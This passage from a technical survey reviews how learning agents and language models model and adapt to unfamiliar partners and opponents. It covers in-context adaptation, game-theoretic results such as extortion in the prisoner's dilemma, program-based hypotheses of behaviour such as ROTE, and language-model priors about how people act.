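When the ego agent couldn't assign jobs, its memory contained much less information about the partner's speeds. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner models form when the ego agent has a use for them. An ego agent that assigns the jobs may also have more evidence, because it can watch its partner do both. This fits the result for an agent that could assign jobs but had trained with only one partner. It had never needed to tell partners apart, yet it also retained more than the agent that couldn't assign jobs.

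Some of the gains reported in the MIX experiments and by Petran and Edelkamp may come from memory alone, because neither the MIX learner with no model nor Petran and Edelkamp's baseline has memory. However, LIAM outscored a policy with memory but no agent model, which suggests that a prediction target can make useful information easier to learn even when memory could supply it.

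## Adapting through the interaction history

The recurrent cooking agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues adjusted to their partners through in-context adaptation, meaning that their behaviour changed in response to the interaction history while the network's weights stayed fixed. "Context" usually means the stretch of history that a sequence model, such as a Transformer, takes as input.

The model of the other agent can be explicit or implicit. An explicit model outputs a prediction, such as the other agent's next action. With an implicit model, the network maps the history directly to its own action, and the other agent is treated as one more unknown part of the environment. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gave two reasons for preferring implicit models: an explicit model may need a huge number of examples before it is useful, and it is often unclear how a policy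 should use its predictions. But an implicit model can only use what fits in its context. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) notes that a longer context lets such a model handle more opponents but requires a larger network and more training.

### Playing people at Pokémon

In competitive Pokémon, each player brings a team of six creatures, and on most turns both players choose at the same time whether to attack or swap in another creature. A player sees the opponent's creatures only as they come into play, so good players infer the rest of the team and try to guess the opponent's next choice.

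In *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 475,000 battles between people. The website hosting these battles records them from a spectator's viewpoint, so the researchers had to reconstruct what each player saw, filling in unrevealed details from statistics about the teams people use.

The opponent's hidden policy $\pi_o$ becomes part of the ego agent's transition rule, $T(s' \mid s, a, \pi_o)$, and the agent is trained to maximize its average return over the opponents it might meet. The network takes the whole battle so far as input and outputs a move. It doesn't have to predict the opponent's team or next choice, so it learns to infer them only if that helps it choose better moves.

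Most of the training was selective imitation. A second output estimated how good each recorded action was, and in one version the network copied only the actions with estimates above its own current average. The largest agent trained this way on human battles had a 41 to 58 per cent chance of beating a randomly chosen player, depending on the edition of the game. After the researchers added games that their agents had played against each other, the best agent's chance rose to between 64 and 80 per cent, which put it in the top 10 per cent of active players.

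The added games had to look different from real ones. At first the agents played them with deliberately odd teams, and results against people improved a great deal. When Grigsby and colleagues added games in which one agent played itself with realistic teams, it became much better at beating itself but not consistently better against people. In the replays, it played as if its human opponents were copies of itself. An agent using Bayes' rule would do the same, because the opening of a real battle now fitted both people and copies of the agent, and the extra games had raised the prior probability of copies.

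A win rate doesn't show how much of this success came from reading the opponent rather than playing well against anyone. A comparison with Foul Play, a search program with a handwritten method for inferring the opponent's team, is suggestive, though the programs differ in many other ways. The agent beat Foul Play in the two oldest editions and drew with it in the other two. The agent sometimes made nonsensical moves late in long battles, particularly against rare teams or uncommon strategies, which had few examples in the human data.

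### Copying the right response to each opponent

In *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2024) also trained an agent entirely from recorded games, this one with an explicit representation of its opponent. Their method, Transformer Against Opponents (TAO), needs both sides' trajectories and a label for the opponent policy in each game. The recordings covered five opponent policies. In nine games out of ten, the ego side played an approximate best response to its opponent. In the rest, it played a response meant for a different opponent, to imitate the noise in real data.

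TAO has three stages:

1. An encoder learns to turn the opponent's trajectories into embeddings, with the same two aims, imitation and identification, as in the method of Grover and colleagues.
2. A second network learns to copy the ego side's recorded actions. Its input is the ego agent's recent history and the embeddings of 20-step excerpts from five of the opponent's trajectories.
3. In live play the weights stay fixed. A window stores the opponent's last five trajectories, and the encoder takes its excerpts from there.

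The third stage requires the opponent's observations, actions and rewards after every episode. LIAM, by contrast, needs such data only in training.

Jing and colleagues prove that TAO is equivalent to posterior sampling (also called Thompson sampling), which means that it plays the best response to one opponent policy drawn at random from its current beliefs. The proof assumes that the network has fitted its training data perfectly and that what an opponent observes doesn't depend on its policy. The second assumption rarely holds in a real game, because an opponent's moves affect what it sees next. The proof that TAO comes to recognise its opponent covers only opponents from the training set.

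Posterior sampling also ignores how much reward the agent may lose while learning its partner's type. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, defection is the best response only to an unconditional cooperator. An ego agent that gives unconditional cooperators a probability of 10 per cent will therefore defect in the first round one time in ten, even if all its other partners are grim triggers, which never cooperate again after a defection.

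Jing and colleagues tested TAO on a grid version of soccer and on a game in which two controlled agents face one opponent. The opponent changed policy every 50 episodes without notice. The table gives average returns against opponents that were absent from training, for two ways of splitting the same eight opponents into a training set and a test set:

| Method | Soccer, split 1 | Soccer, split 2 | Two against one, split 1 | Two against one, split 2 |
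|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.55 | 0.65 | 109.5 | 39.2 |
| TAO without the first stage | 0.52 | 0.42 | 81.5 | 31.2 |
| LIAM | 0.47 | 0.47 | 60.5 | 17.1 |
| MeLIBA | 0.41 | 0.42 | 48.5 | 19.3 |

TAO also adapted faster. In a third split, it took 3.8 episodes on average to reach a preset return against new soccer opponents, compared with 7.7 for LIAM and 12.5 for MeLIBA. Part of this lead may come from TAO's access to the opponent's trajectories.

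These new opponents were similar to the training opponents. In that third split, one training opponent chased the ball and then attacked, and another chased it and then ran away with it. Two of the three test opponents guarded their goal when they didn't have the ball, and when they had it, they attacked or ran away as the training opponents did. The third had learned by self-play with the same algorithm as one of the training opponents, but for twice as long. The results show that TAO can respond to new combinations of familiar behaviour, which is easier than responding to an unfamiliar strategy.

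With new opponents, returns fell once the history window held more than five trajectories, probably because it still contained games against the previous opponent.

### Predicting the opponent and planning ahead

TAO's response comes directly from its network, whereas *Opponent Modeling with In-context Search* (Jing, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds a planning step before each move. Its system, OMIS, uses one Transformer with three outputs: an actor that proposes the ego agent's action, an imitator that predicts the opponent's action, and a critic that estimates the return from the current state. All three use the same context, which combines excerpts from the opponent's earlier episodes with the current episode so far.

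To train it, the researchers first used reinforcement learning to find a best response to each of ten opponent policies, then recorded games between each opponent and its best response. The actor learned to copy the best responses, the imitator to copy the opponents, and the critic to predict the returns.

During play, OMIS tries out each legal action $a$ in simulation. It plays $M$ imagined games from that action, with the actor and the imitator choosing the moves for $L$ further steps, then uses the critic to estimate the rest:

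$$\hat Q(s^t, a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{L}\gamma^k\, \hat r_m^{\,t+k} + \gamma^{L+1}\, \hat V_m^{\,t+L+1}\right].$$

Here $\hat r_m$ and $\hat V_m$ are the simulated rewards and the critic's estimate in imagined game $m$. OMIS takes the action with the highest $\hat Q$ if the magnitude of that estimate exceeds a threshold, and otherwise follows the actor. It uses a threshold because the search relies on an imperfect imitator and critic. For negotiation, *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) uses a prompted language model in place of the imitator.

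Under assumptions like TAO's, a theorem shows that OMIS without its search treats an unfamiliar opponent as the training policy with the smallest relative entropy from the opponent's own, and plays the best response to that policy. Jing and colleagues present this as good generalisation, but the closest training policy may still call for the wrong response. Bayes' rule made the same kind of match when it classed the player who cooperated 60 per cent of the time as a 30 per cent cooperator. A second theorem guarantees that the search improves on the actor, but only against the policy that OMIS has recognised, so the guarantee doesn't cover an opponent it has misidentified.

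In practice, the search helped with new opponents. In a predator game, foraging and a cooking game, OMIS earned higher average returns than LIAM, MeLIBA and several methods that update their weights during play, even though its predictions were rather inaccurate. The imitator's accuracy fell from 60 per cent with familiar opponents to 46 per cent with new ones in the predator game, from 63 to 56 in foraging, and from 80 to 64 in cooking. A rival search with a scripted opponent model sometimes did worse than OMIS's actor without search. This suggests that an opponent model has to adapt to be useful for planning, although the two searches also used different algorithms.

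The main version of OMIS uses the exact rules of the game. With a learned simulator instead, OMIS lost some of its advantage but still beat the actor alone. In all three games, the ego agent could see the full state, and the new opponents came from the same training process as the familiar ones.

### When the other agent is learning too

TAO and OMIS both assume that the modelled agent keeps one policy for at least a whole episode, and Jing and colleagues warn that OMIS may struggle with opponents that learn continuously. Such an opponent's past behaviour does not reliably predict its future behaviour, and the ego agent's own actions affect what the opponent learns.

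An ego agent can try to predict where that learning will lead. *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) simulates how the opponent might improve its policy, how it might improve again in response to the ego agent's reply, and so on. It then mixes these simulated policies, giving more weight to those that better match the opponent's actual behaviour. Other methods assume that the opponent follows a specific learning rule and calculate how the ego agent's behaviour will alter the opponent's next update. This calculation is inconsistent if the opponent is doing the same.

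Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, used no such rule. Their agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 1, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player loses 1. Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a scripted player. The scripted player had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Unconditional cooperators, tit-for-tat players and grim triggers are special cases of this design. The learning agents weren't told which kind of player they were facing.

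Weis and colleagues tried one explicit and one implicit kind of learner, both with a recurrent network that reads the whole game. The explicit kind, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), predicts upcoming observations, which include the other player's moves, along with rewards and its own actions. It simulates 15 rounds ahead and chooses actions with probability

$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto p(a \mid h)\,\exp\big(\beta\,\hat Q(h,a)\big),$$

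where $p$ is the network's prediction of its own action, $\hat Q$ is the simulated return and $\beta$ controls how strongly the return counts. PPI then retrains on the new games, which helps to keep the other player's current policy among those it expects, as the grain-of-truth condition requires. The implicit kind uses a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called A2C and makes no predictions about the other player's moves.

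Both kinds of learner learned to cooperate with others of their own kind. Cooperation disappeared in two variants. In one, the learners never met scripted players. In the other, they did, but at the start of each game they received either the scripted opponent's five probabilities or a signal that the opponent was another learner. This information lets an agent keep separate policies for scripted players and learners, so it doesn't need to adapt to another learner during a game.

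According to Weis and colleagues, more information about the opponent ruins cooperation because of extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the other player's best option while the extortioner keeps most of the gains. Suppose an extortioner cooperates 80 per cent of the time after the other player cooperates, and never after a defection. Defecting gains the other player 1 point now but loses it 1.6 points on average in the next round. The other player therefore does best to cooperate throughout, which earns it 0.6 points per round while the extortioner earns 1.2.

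An agent that adapts to whatever it meets is an ideal victim. The researchers demonstrated this in stages with PPI:

1. They trained an agent only against scripted players. It learned to identify each one during a game and move to the best response.
2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Each one's pressure made cooperation pay for the other, so both cooperated more within each game, and the weight updates then reinforced the change.

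In the mixed pool, these stages happen together. The scripted players keep the learners adaptable, which makes them vulnerable to extortion, and extortion by both sides pushes them towards cooperation. Each learner adapts within a game by using its context and between games by updating its weights. In the staged version, A2C was less reliable than PPI, and some A2C runs fell back into mutual defection.

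The result covers one small game, and the learners cooperated with others of the same design that had trained alongside them. It is not known how they would treat an unfamiliar learner, and the frozen agent's results give some cause for concern. That agent could adapt to any of the scripted players, but it did worse than the first opponent that had trained to exploit its adaptability.

### A benchmark where more history did not help

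Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested in-context adaptation with much less familiar partners. Their benchmark, ICRL4AHT, uses the two-player cooking game OvercookedV2. Each player sees only a 5 × 5 area, the recipe changes after every correct delivery, and wrong dishes lose points. The training partners were 80 policies trained by reinforcement learning. The test partners followed handwritten scripts from four families, ranging from one that contributes very little to one that can do the whole job alone. The scripted and learned partners chose different actions in most of the situations sampled.

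The benchmark's two main methods learn from recordings of a reinforcement learner that starts from nothing and gradually gets better with one partner:

- **Algorithm distillation (AD)** predicts the learner's next action from its recent history. Because the learner improves from episode to episode, a network that continues the pattern should improve too when it plays with someone new.
- **The decision-pretrained transformer (DPT)** predicts what the fully trained learner would do, given the current observation and a sample of earlier steps with the same partner.

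Jing and colleagues ran one track with new partners in familiar kitchens and another in which the kitchen was new as well. The table gives average returns, including those of AMAGO, a third method that learns from the same recordings but trains for reward:

| Track | AD | DPT | AMAGO | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, six familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New partners, two new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

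Returns stayed almost flat throughout each 100-episode test. For every method, returns in the last 20 episodes differed little from those in the first 20.

AD and DPT matched or beat random play in five of the six familiar kitchens. In the sixth, a wide layout, AD averaged −7.9 and DPT −15.9, while random play scored zero. The negative scores mean that wrong deliveries outweighed correct ones when the trained agents took part. In the other wide kitchen, DPT scored 9.1 and AD 5.5, against 0.2 for random play.

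The remaining four kitchens provide little evidence about adaptation, because the partner seems to have determined the score almost regardless of what the ego agent did. With the most capable scripted partner, even random play scored between 35 and 40, and AD and DPT scored exactly 40. With the two least capable families, no method scored above zero. The new kitchens provide clearer evidence of harm from AD and DPT. In one of them, the most capable partner scored 17.9 alongside random play but only 3.3 with AD and 2.3 with DPT.

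The researchers then changed one thing at a time, with results mostly for the harder kitchens:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Show the partner's actions | In the worst familiar kitchen, AD rose to −3.6 and DPT to −11.8 |
| Lengthen the context from 500 to 2,000 steps | There, AD fell slightly to −8.8 and DPT rose to −8.7 |
| Lengthen it further, to 10,000 steps | Modest further gains at best |
| Use a larger network and train for longer | Modest gains with new partners, little in new kitchens |
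| Replace AD's Transformer with a recurrent network | Changes of at most 1.4 points |
| Test with new learned partners instead of scripted ones | Somewhat better returns, still little improvement over time |

The gap between training and test partners must account for some of the low scores, since returns rose when the partners were more familiar (last row). But it can't fully explain the flat curves, which persisted with learned partners too. Network size and architecture don't seem to be the main problem either, and AMAGO's similar results make it unlikely that training on action prediction is the only cause.

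DPT is handicapped because it receives only the present observation and steps from episodes that have already ended, while the agent whose actions it copies can remember the current episode. With a 5 × 5 view, DPT cannot keep track of a pot it saw a moment ago.

The remaining possible cause is the training data, which all these variants shared. Each recording covers 146 episodes of an agent that began without knowing how to play, so its improvement probably came more from learning to cook than from learning about its partner. The standard 500-step context spans only five of those episodes. The agent barely improves in that time, so AD can predict its next action well without modelling that improvement. A 10,000-step context spans 100 episodes and still helped little in the hardest kitchen, so the short context can't be the only cause.

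A more likely cause is that training on the recordings did too little to make the networks use information about the partner. The learners in the prisoner's dilemma met a new scripted player in half their games, and a good response to one could be a very bad response to the next. The 80 cooking partners may not have required such different responses. Jing and colleagues' ablations don't test this. A direct test would be to train the same networks with pairs of partners that call for opposite behaviour, such as one that always fetches the ingredients and one that never does, and check whether returns then rise from one episode to the next.

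## Programs and language models as hypotheses about others

HBA needed a person to write its list of types, and later methods learned theirs from many agents playing the same game. A pretrained language model is another source of candidate types. It is a network trained to predict text, including descriptions of how people behave and a great deal of code that controls game characters. Given a record of an agent's moves, it can propose explanations such as "this player follows the wall clockwise" without any earlier data from that game.

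The language model, rather than the designer, writes the list of possible explanations. There is still a prior, because the explanations the model proposes depend on the text it was trained on.

### Writing the other agent as a program

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, have a language model write its explanations as Python programs. Their reasoning is that much everyday behaviour follows a routine. To predict a pedestrian at a crossing, it is usually enough to know the rule "wait for the green light, then cross", and the pedestrian's destination doesn't matter. Their method, ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), works as follows:

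1. The language model can first turn the recorded trajectory into a description in words. This step is optional.
2. The language model writes 30 short programs, each of which takes an observation and returns an action. The prompt asks it to treat the agent as a deterministic machine with a few internal states, even if the real agent is nothing of the kind.
3. ROTE runs each program on the recorded observations. It replaces programs that crash or that match none of 20 observed actions, with at most two new attempts.
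4. ROTE weights each program by how well it fits the agent's actions.
5. To predict the next action, ROTE runs the programs on the current observation and adds up the weights behind each action.

The programs are deterministic, so ROTE needs a noise model to compare them with an agent that sometimes deviates. If there are $|A|$ possible actions, a program $\lambda$ gives probability $1-\epsilon$ to the action it returns and $\epsilon/(|A|-1)$ to each of the others. The weight is then

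$$P(\lambda \mid h^t) \propto P_0(\lambda)\prod_{\tau<t}\pi_\lambda(a_j^\tau \mid o_j^\tau),$$

which is Bayesian updating over a list of types. $P_0(\lambda)$ is the probability that the language model gave to the program's text, obtained by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). Longer programs tend to get a lower $P_0$, because every extra token multiplies it by a number below 1.

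Strictly speaking, $P_0$ is not a prior, because the language model has the agent's history in its prompt when it writes the programs. The same evidence therefore counts twice, once in $P_0$ and again in the product. The replacement test in step 3 is also very lenient. With six actions, a program that picked at random would match about three of the 20, so the test removes little except broken code.

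### Two programs and three moves

Suppose an agent on a grid can stay, interact with an object or move in four directions, and the language model has written two programs:

- **Patrol** walks left until it reaches a wall, then right until it reaches a wall, and repeats.
- **Fetch** walks to a green block that is two columns to the left and five rows up, moving sideways first.

The agent moves left, left and then up, and is still some distance from the left wall. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, each program gives probability 0.9 to the action it returns and 0.02 to each of the other five. Patrol is the simpler program, so suppose it starts with a weight of 0.8.

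| | Patrol | Fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of "left" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of "left" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of "up" | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.013 | 0.146 |
| Weight after three moves | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The first two moves leave the weights unchanged because both programs predicted them. For the fourth move, Patrol returns "left" and Fetch returns "up". The combined forecast is 83 per cent for up, 9 per cent for left and 2 per cent for each of the other four actions.

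Patrol remains a possible hypothesis because, under the noise model, the agent may have only slipped. One more step to the left would restore the original weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

### How well the programs predict

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in two environments. Construction is a small grid with walls and coloured blocks, where the agents followed ten handwritten scripts, such as patrolling the border or carrying a green block to a corner. ROTE observed about 20 moves, without access to the scripts, and predicted the next ten. Partnr is a simulated home where language-model agents do chores with a partial view of the rooms. There, ROTE predicted which of 19 tools, or high-level actions, an agent would use next.

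One rival method simply asked a language model for the next action. Another, AutoToM, has a language model propose beliefs and goals for the agent and then works out which of them best explain its actions. The table gives the share of correct predictions for each method's best version:

| | Scripted agents | People | Household agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Asking a language model directly | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
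| AutoToM | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Guessing evenly | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

ROTE also beat behavioural cloning in all three tests. The comparison with AutoToM is less informative. AutoToM scored exactly zero with two of the three language models, which suggests that it wasn't producing usable answers. The language models were all small, with 8 to 16 billion parameters.

For the "people" column, ten volunteers acted out their own interpretations of the ten scripts. Another 25 people then tried to predict the volunteers' moves. ROTE predicted the next move about as accurately as they did, although they had watched three extra trajectories. The human predictors did better on purposeful tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, while ROTE did better on repetitive ones, such as walking up and down.

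This result is narrower than the phrase "human-level prediction of human behaviour" suggests. The volunteers performed routines that the researchers had chosen, which suits a method that looks for routines. People acting freely may be harder to capture in a short program. The accuracy of 0.33 is also only twice that of guessing.

ROTE takes longer than direct prompting or behavioural cloning to make a single prediction, because it must first generate 30 programs, which can be up to 2,000 tokens each, or 60,000 in total. But running a finished program takes almost no computation, whereas the other two language-model methods have to generate new text for every step. On long forecasts in Construction, ROTE's computing time therefore grew far more slowly than theirs.

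The optional description in step 1 made little difference in Construction, but in Partnr it cut accuracy from 0.54 to 0.16. Partnr's observations are already detailed text, and a summary leaves out details that the programs need.

Programs can also explain individual mistakes. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) describes a method in which a language model edits a reference program for a grid puzzle until the program produces the same wrong answer as the person or machine being studied. For larger grids, the method accepts a program whose output differs from that answer in up to two cells. This tolerance plays a similar role to ROTE's $\epsilon$.

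### Hypotheses in words

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, keep their hypotheses in ordinary language. Their agent asks GPT-4 to describe another player's strategy, given a memory of past encounters and the best hypotheses so far. GPT-4 then uses each hypothesis to predict what the other player will do next. A correct prediction earns the hypothesis $r = 1$ and a wrong one $r = -1$, and its value changes by

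$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V).$$

Once a hypothesis reaches a score of 0.7, the agent plans with it. Until one does, the agent uses its latest hypothesis and keeps re-testing the top five. Four correct predictions in a row raise a hypothesis's score from zero to 0.76, and a single miss then drops it to 0.23, so the agent can abandon a hypothesis quickly when the other player changes strategy.

However, this rule works badly for players who randomise. If a hypothesis is correct a fraction $p$ of the time, its value averages $2p - 1$, so it has to be right 85 per cent of the time to average 0.7. The hypothesis "plays rock 60 per cent of the time" would average only 0.2 even if it were exactly true. Bayes' rule doesn't have this problem, because it compares hypotheses with each other instead of with a fixed threshold.

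Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 scenarios from Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent games. In one game, two players collect resources that stand for rock, paper and scissors before they challenge each other. The agent outscored every rival method against all nine opponents, including one that always plays the best response to the agent's previous choice. Its rewards were near zero or negative while it gathered information, began to rise once it had produced a good hypothesis, and increased markedly just before that hypothesis reached the threshold. The agent also came first in every cooking scenario and in six of the eight scenarios of an eight-player version of rock-paper-scissors.

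In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent came first in only five of ten scenarios, and a reinforcement learner called OPRE earned more overall. Cross and colleagues point out that fixed rules such as tit-for-tat can do well in this game without identifying the partner, and that OPRE was better at moving around the map. Each result is an average of only five episodes.

Removing parts of the system showed that scoring hypotheses mattered. GPT-4 found the right explanation by reasoning alone only some of the time. Revising earlier hypotheses helped most against the opponent that counters the previous move, whose strategy is hard to guess on the first try. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 or Llama-3-70B made the results much worse.

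### When the list of types stays

A language model can also choose from a list of hypotheses that someone else has written. *RECOLLAB* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) uses GPT-5 to sort partners in the cooking game Overcooked into five predefined types, such as one trained to focus on plates and another on serving. The ego agent observes its partner for 20 steps and summarises the partner's behaviour with statistics such as time spent near the plates. GPT-5 receives this summary, the typical statistics for each type and five similar examples from a database. The ego agent then switches to a policy trained for the type that GPT-5 picks.

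The table gives the share of partners identified correctly, with the average return in brackets:

| | Cramped room | Asymmetric kitchen | Ring-shaped kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with examples | 0.92 (121) | 0.77 (182) | 0.96 (146) |
| GPT-5 without examples | 0.66 (103) | 0.39 (150) | 0.35 (66) |
| PLASTIC | 0.81 (119) | 0.69 (201) | 0.58 (134) |
| Logistic regression | 0.96 (130) | 0.69 (201) | 0.81 (140) |

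GPT-5's general knowledge contributed little here. Without examples, GPT-5 was the least accurate of the four methods in every kitchen. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier using the same kind of statistics, was competitive throughout. In the asymmetric kitchen, GPT-5 with examples identified the most partners but earned less than an agent that never adapted, which averaged 190. Wallace and colleagues conclude that identifying the partner's type does not guarantee a high return.

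### The prior that comes from text

ROTE and Hypothetical Minds don't use a handwritten list of types, but people still shaped their hypotheses. The prompt for ROTE specifies machines with a few states. In Hypothetical Minds, the researchers wrote the rules of each game into the prompt and built the structure that tests hypotheses. The language model supplies the list itself, and Cross and colleagues state that the prior in Hypothetical Minds is partly the background knowledge in the model's weights.

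ROTE's results suggest that the language model's training text matters a lot. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that such text contains many grid games and programs for the agents in them. For scripted agents, ROTE reached 0.52 with a 16-billion-parameter model specialised in code, but at most 0.31 with a general model of the same size from the same developer. Part of the difference may be that the general model wrote more programs that failed to run.

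The text introduces its own bias into predictions about people. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked language models to predict thousands of human choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 60 per cent chance of $10. The second option is worth $6 on average, so someone maximising expected value would take it. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with this rule, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. Its predictions were closer to people's choices when the prompt said the players were monkeys.

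Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse problem, inferring what someone likes from what they choose. GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants, because people also assume that others are more rational than they really are. Armstrong and Mindermann had argued that inferring goals requires an assumption about rationality, and that a program might use the one people share. GPT-4o seems to have learned that assumption from text, including its overestimate of how rational people are. The models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones may differ.

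Researchers can measure such a prior directly. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) introduced a method that repeatedly feeds a model's estimate back to it through a small sample of data. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) applied this method to the trust game, in which one player sends money, the amount triples, and the other player decides how much to return. A language model sees five exchanges and estimates the share that the second player will return next time. A program generates five new exchanges from that estimate, the model estimates again, and the process continues for 30 rounds. Because five exchanges carry little information, the starting data soon stop affecting the estimates, which settle into a distribution that reflects the model's expectations.

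In experiments with people, the second player returns 37 per cent on average. Of the 20 language models tested, GPT-4.1 had the prior closest to the human distribution. The priors for GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast favoured lower returns, and the prior for Llama-3.1-70B had two separate peaks, which could correspond to two kinds of player. Switching an ego agent to another language model could therefore give it quite different initial expectations of a stranger. The method is guaranteed to recover the prior only if the model follows Bayes' rule, which language models may do only roughly. But the prior recovered from GPT-4.1 predicted that model's decisions slightly better than the human distribution did.

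A language model replaces the handwritten prior with one drawn largely from human text. The new prior covers far more kinds of behaviour but is harder to check. A designer can read all six of HBA's types for rock-paper-scissors, but can see a language model's prior only through samples. Unlike an embedding, each sample is at least readable, as a program or a sentence.

### Leaving the inference to the language model

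ROTE uses the language model to propose hypotheses and ordinary arithmetic to weigh them. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a system that separates these steps in the same way to infer an agent's preferences. Good evidence supports keeping the two steps separate.

In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models the record of a rock-paper-scissors match and a list of possible strategies, and asked which ones the players were using. A simple program that calculated how likely each strategy made the observed moves was right every time. The language models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were often wrong. They generally got worse as the record grew from 100 to 1,000 rounds, even though the longer record contained more evidence. Most were also worse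 at identifying strategies that depended on earlier moves than strategies that played each move with a fixed frequency.

A language model can play well despite such errors. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in the prisoner's dilemma against five fixed strategies. Against a partner that chose at random, the model identified the strategy only 26 per cent of the time but gave the best action a probability of 0.87. Always defecting is the best response to a random partner, and the model also tended to defect when unsure.

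The same habit worked badly against tit-for-tat. After some mutual defection, the model increasingly mistook its partner for one that always defects, and it kept defecting. In almost 95 per cent of the tit-for-tat rounds where its final identification was wrong, the model had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. But the model saw only the last ten rounds, and if both players defected in all of them, tit-for-tat looks the same as constant defection. The model therefore could not have avoided some of the mistakes without cooperating once as a test.

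### Hide-and-seek against opponents with known beliefs

Researchers can test whether a language model tracks an opponent's beliefs only if they know what those beliefs are. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) therefore used programs as opponents in a repeated game of hide-and-seek, a form of matching pennies in which each player picks one of two hiding places and the seeker wants a match. Some opponents followed simple habits, such as repeating a move that had just won. Others, called ToM0, ToM1 and ToM2, estimated what the ego agent would do next. ToM0 learned how often the ego agent picked each place, and the higher levels treated the ego agent as a learner too. Because the opponents were programs, the researchers could read off each one's exact belief and probability of choosing each place.

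The tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.4. Larger models did not reliably play better. Against ToM2, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost more points than the 3-billion-parameter version.

Training on good moves improved play. In 50-round matches against ToM2, the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost an average of 13.5 points as the seeker and 14.4 as the hider. After training, it gained an average of 2.3 points as the seeker and lost 1.2 as the hider. A second version, trained to state a prediction before moving, also improved in both roles. But on recorded matches, its forecasts of the opponent's move were less accurate than always answering 50 per cent, with a mean squared error of 0.131 compared with 0.052. Its estimates of the opponent's beliefs were also less accurate than a constant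 answer.

An agent can play better and still forecast poorly, because the best move depends only on which place the opponent is more likely to choose. If the opponent will choose the first place with probability 0.55, a forecast of 0.95 is badly wrong but leads to the same move as the correct one.

Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B directly on the opponent's probabilities. The prompts specified the opponent's type, parameters and starting state. The error was 0.012 with this information and 0.052 on the same decisions without it. The trained model was much better at using a description of the opponent than at inferring one from the history.

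The researchers continued the training in two ways, once with the specification in every example and once with it missing from half of them. On new matches without the specification, the second version had an error of 0.034, about 32 per cent lower than the first version's 0.049. Its forecasts were better for ToM1 and ToM2 but worse for ToM0, the simplest of the three.

GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap without any special training. It chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions (66.7 per cent) when it worked from its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and in 52 (96.3 per cent) when the prompt gave the true belief. GPT-5.4 can therefore use a correct belief, but the task is fairly easy once the belief is given, because a seeker will probably look where it expects the hider to be.

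Working out the belief was harder. In a separate test with 24 matches, GPT-5.4's estimates had an error of 0.027, about twice the error from always giving the same answer. Asking it to state the belief first did not clearly improve its forecasts of the opponent's move, which had an error of about 0.06. A predictor trained specifically for this game reached 0.019 from the same histories, so the histories contained useful information that GPT-5.4 did not extract. More capable models were available by late 2026 and may extract more of it.

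## Results with agents not met in training

A "new" agent can be a near-copy of one the ego agent trained with, or a person playing the game for the first time. Both are tests of strong generalisation, which requires only that the agent was absent from training. It helps to sort results by where the new agent came from:

| New agent | What it shares with the training agents | What may be new |
|---|---|---|
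| Same algorithm, new random seed | Reward, network and way of learning | Conventions that arose by chance |
| Another learning algorithm | The aim of earning reward | Conventions the first algorithm rarely finds |
| Script | Little beyond the rules of the game | Behaviour that no reward would produce |
| Person | Little beyond the rules of the game | Mistakes, learning and changes of mind during play |

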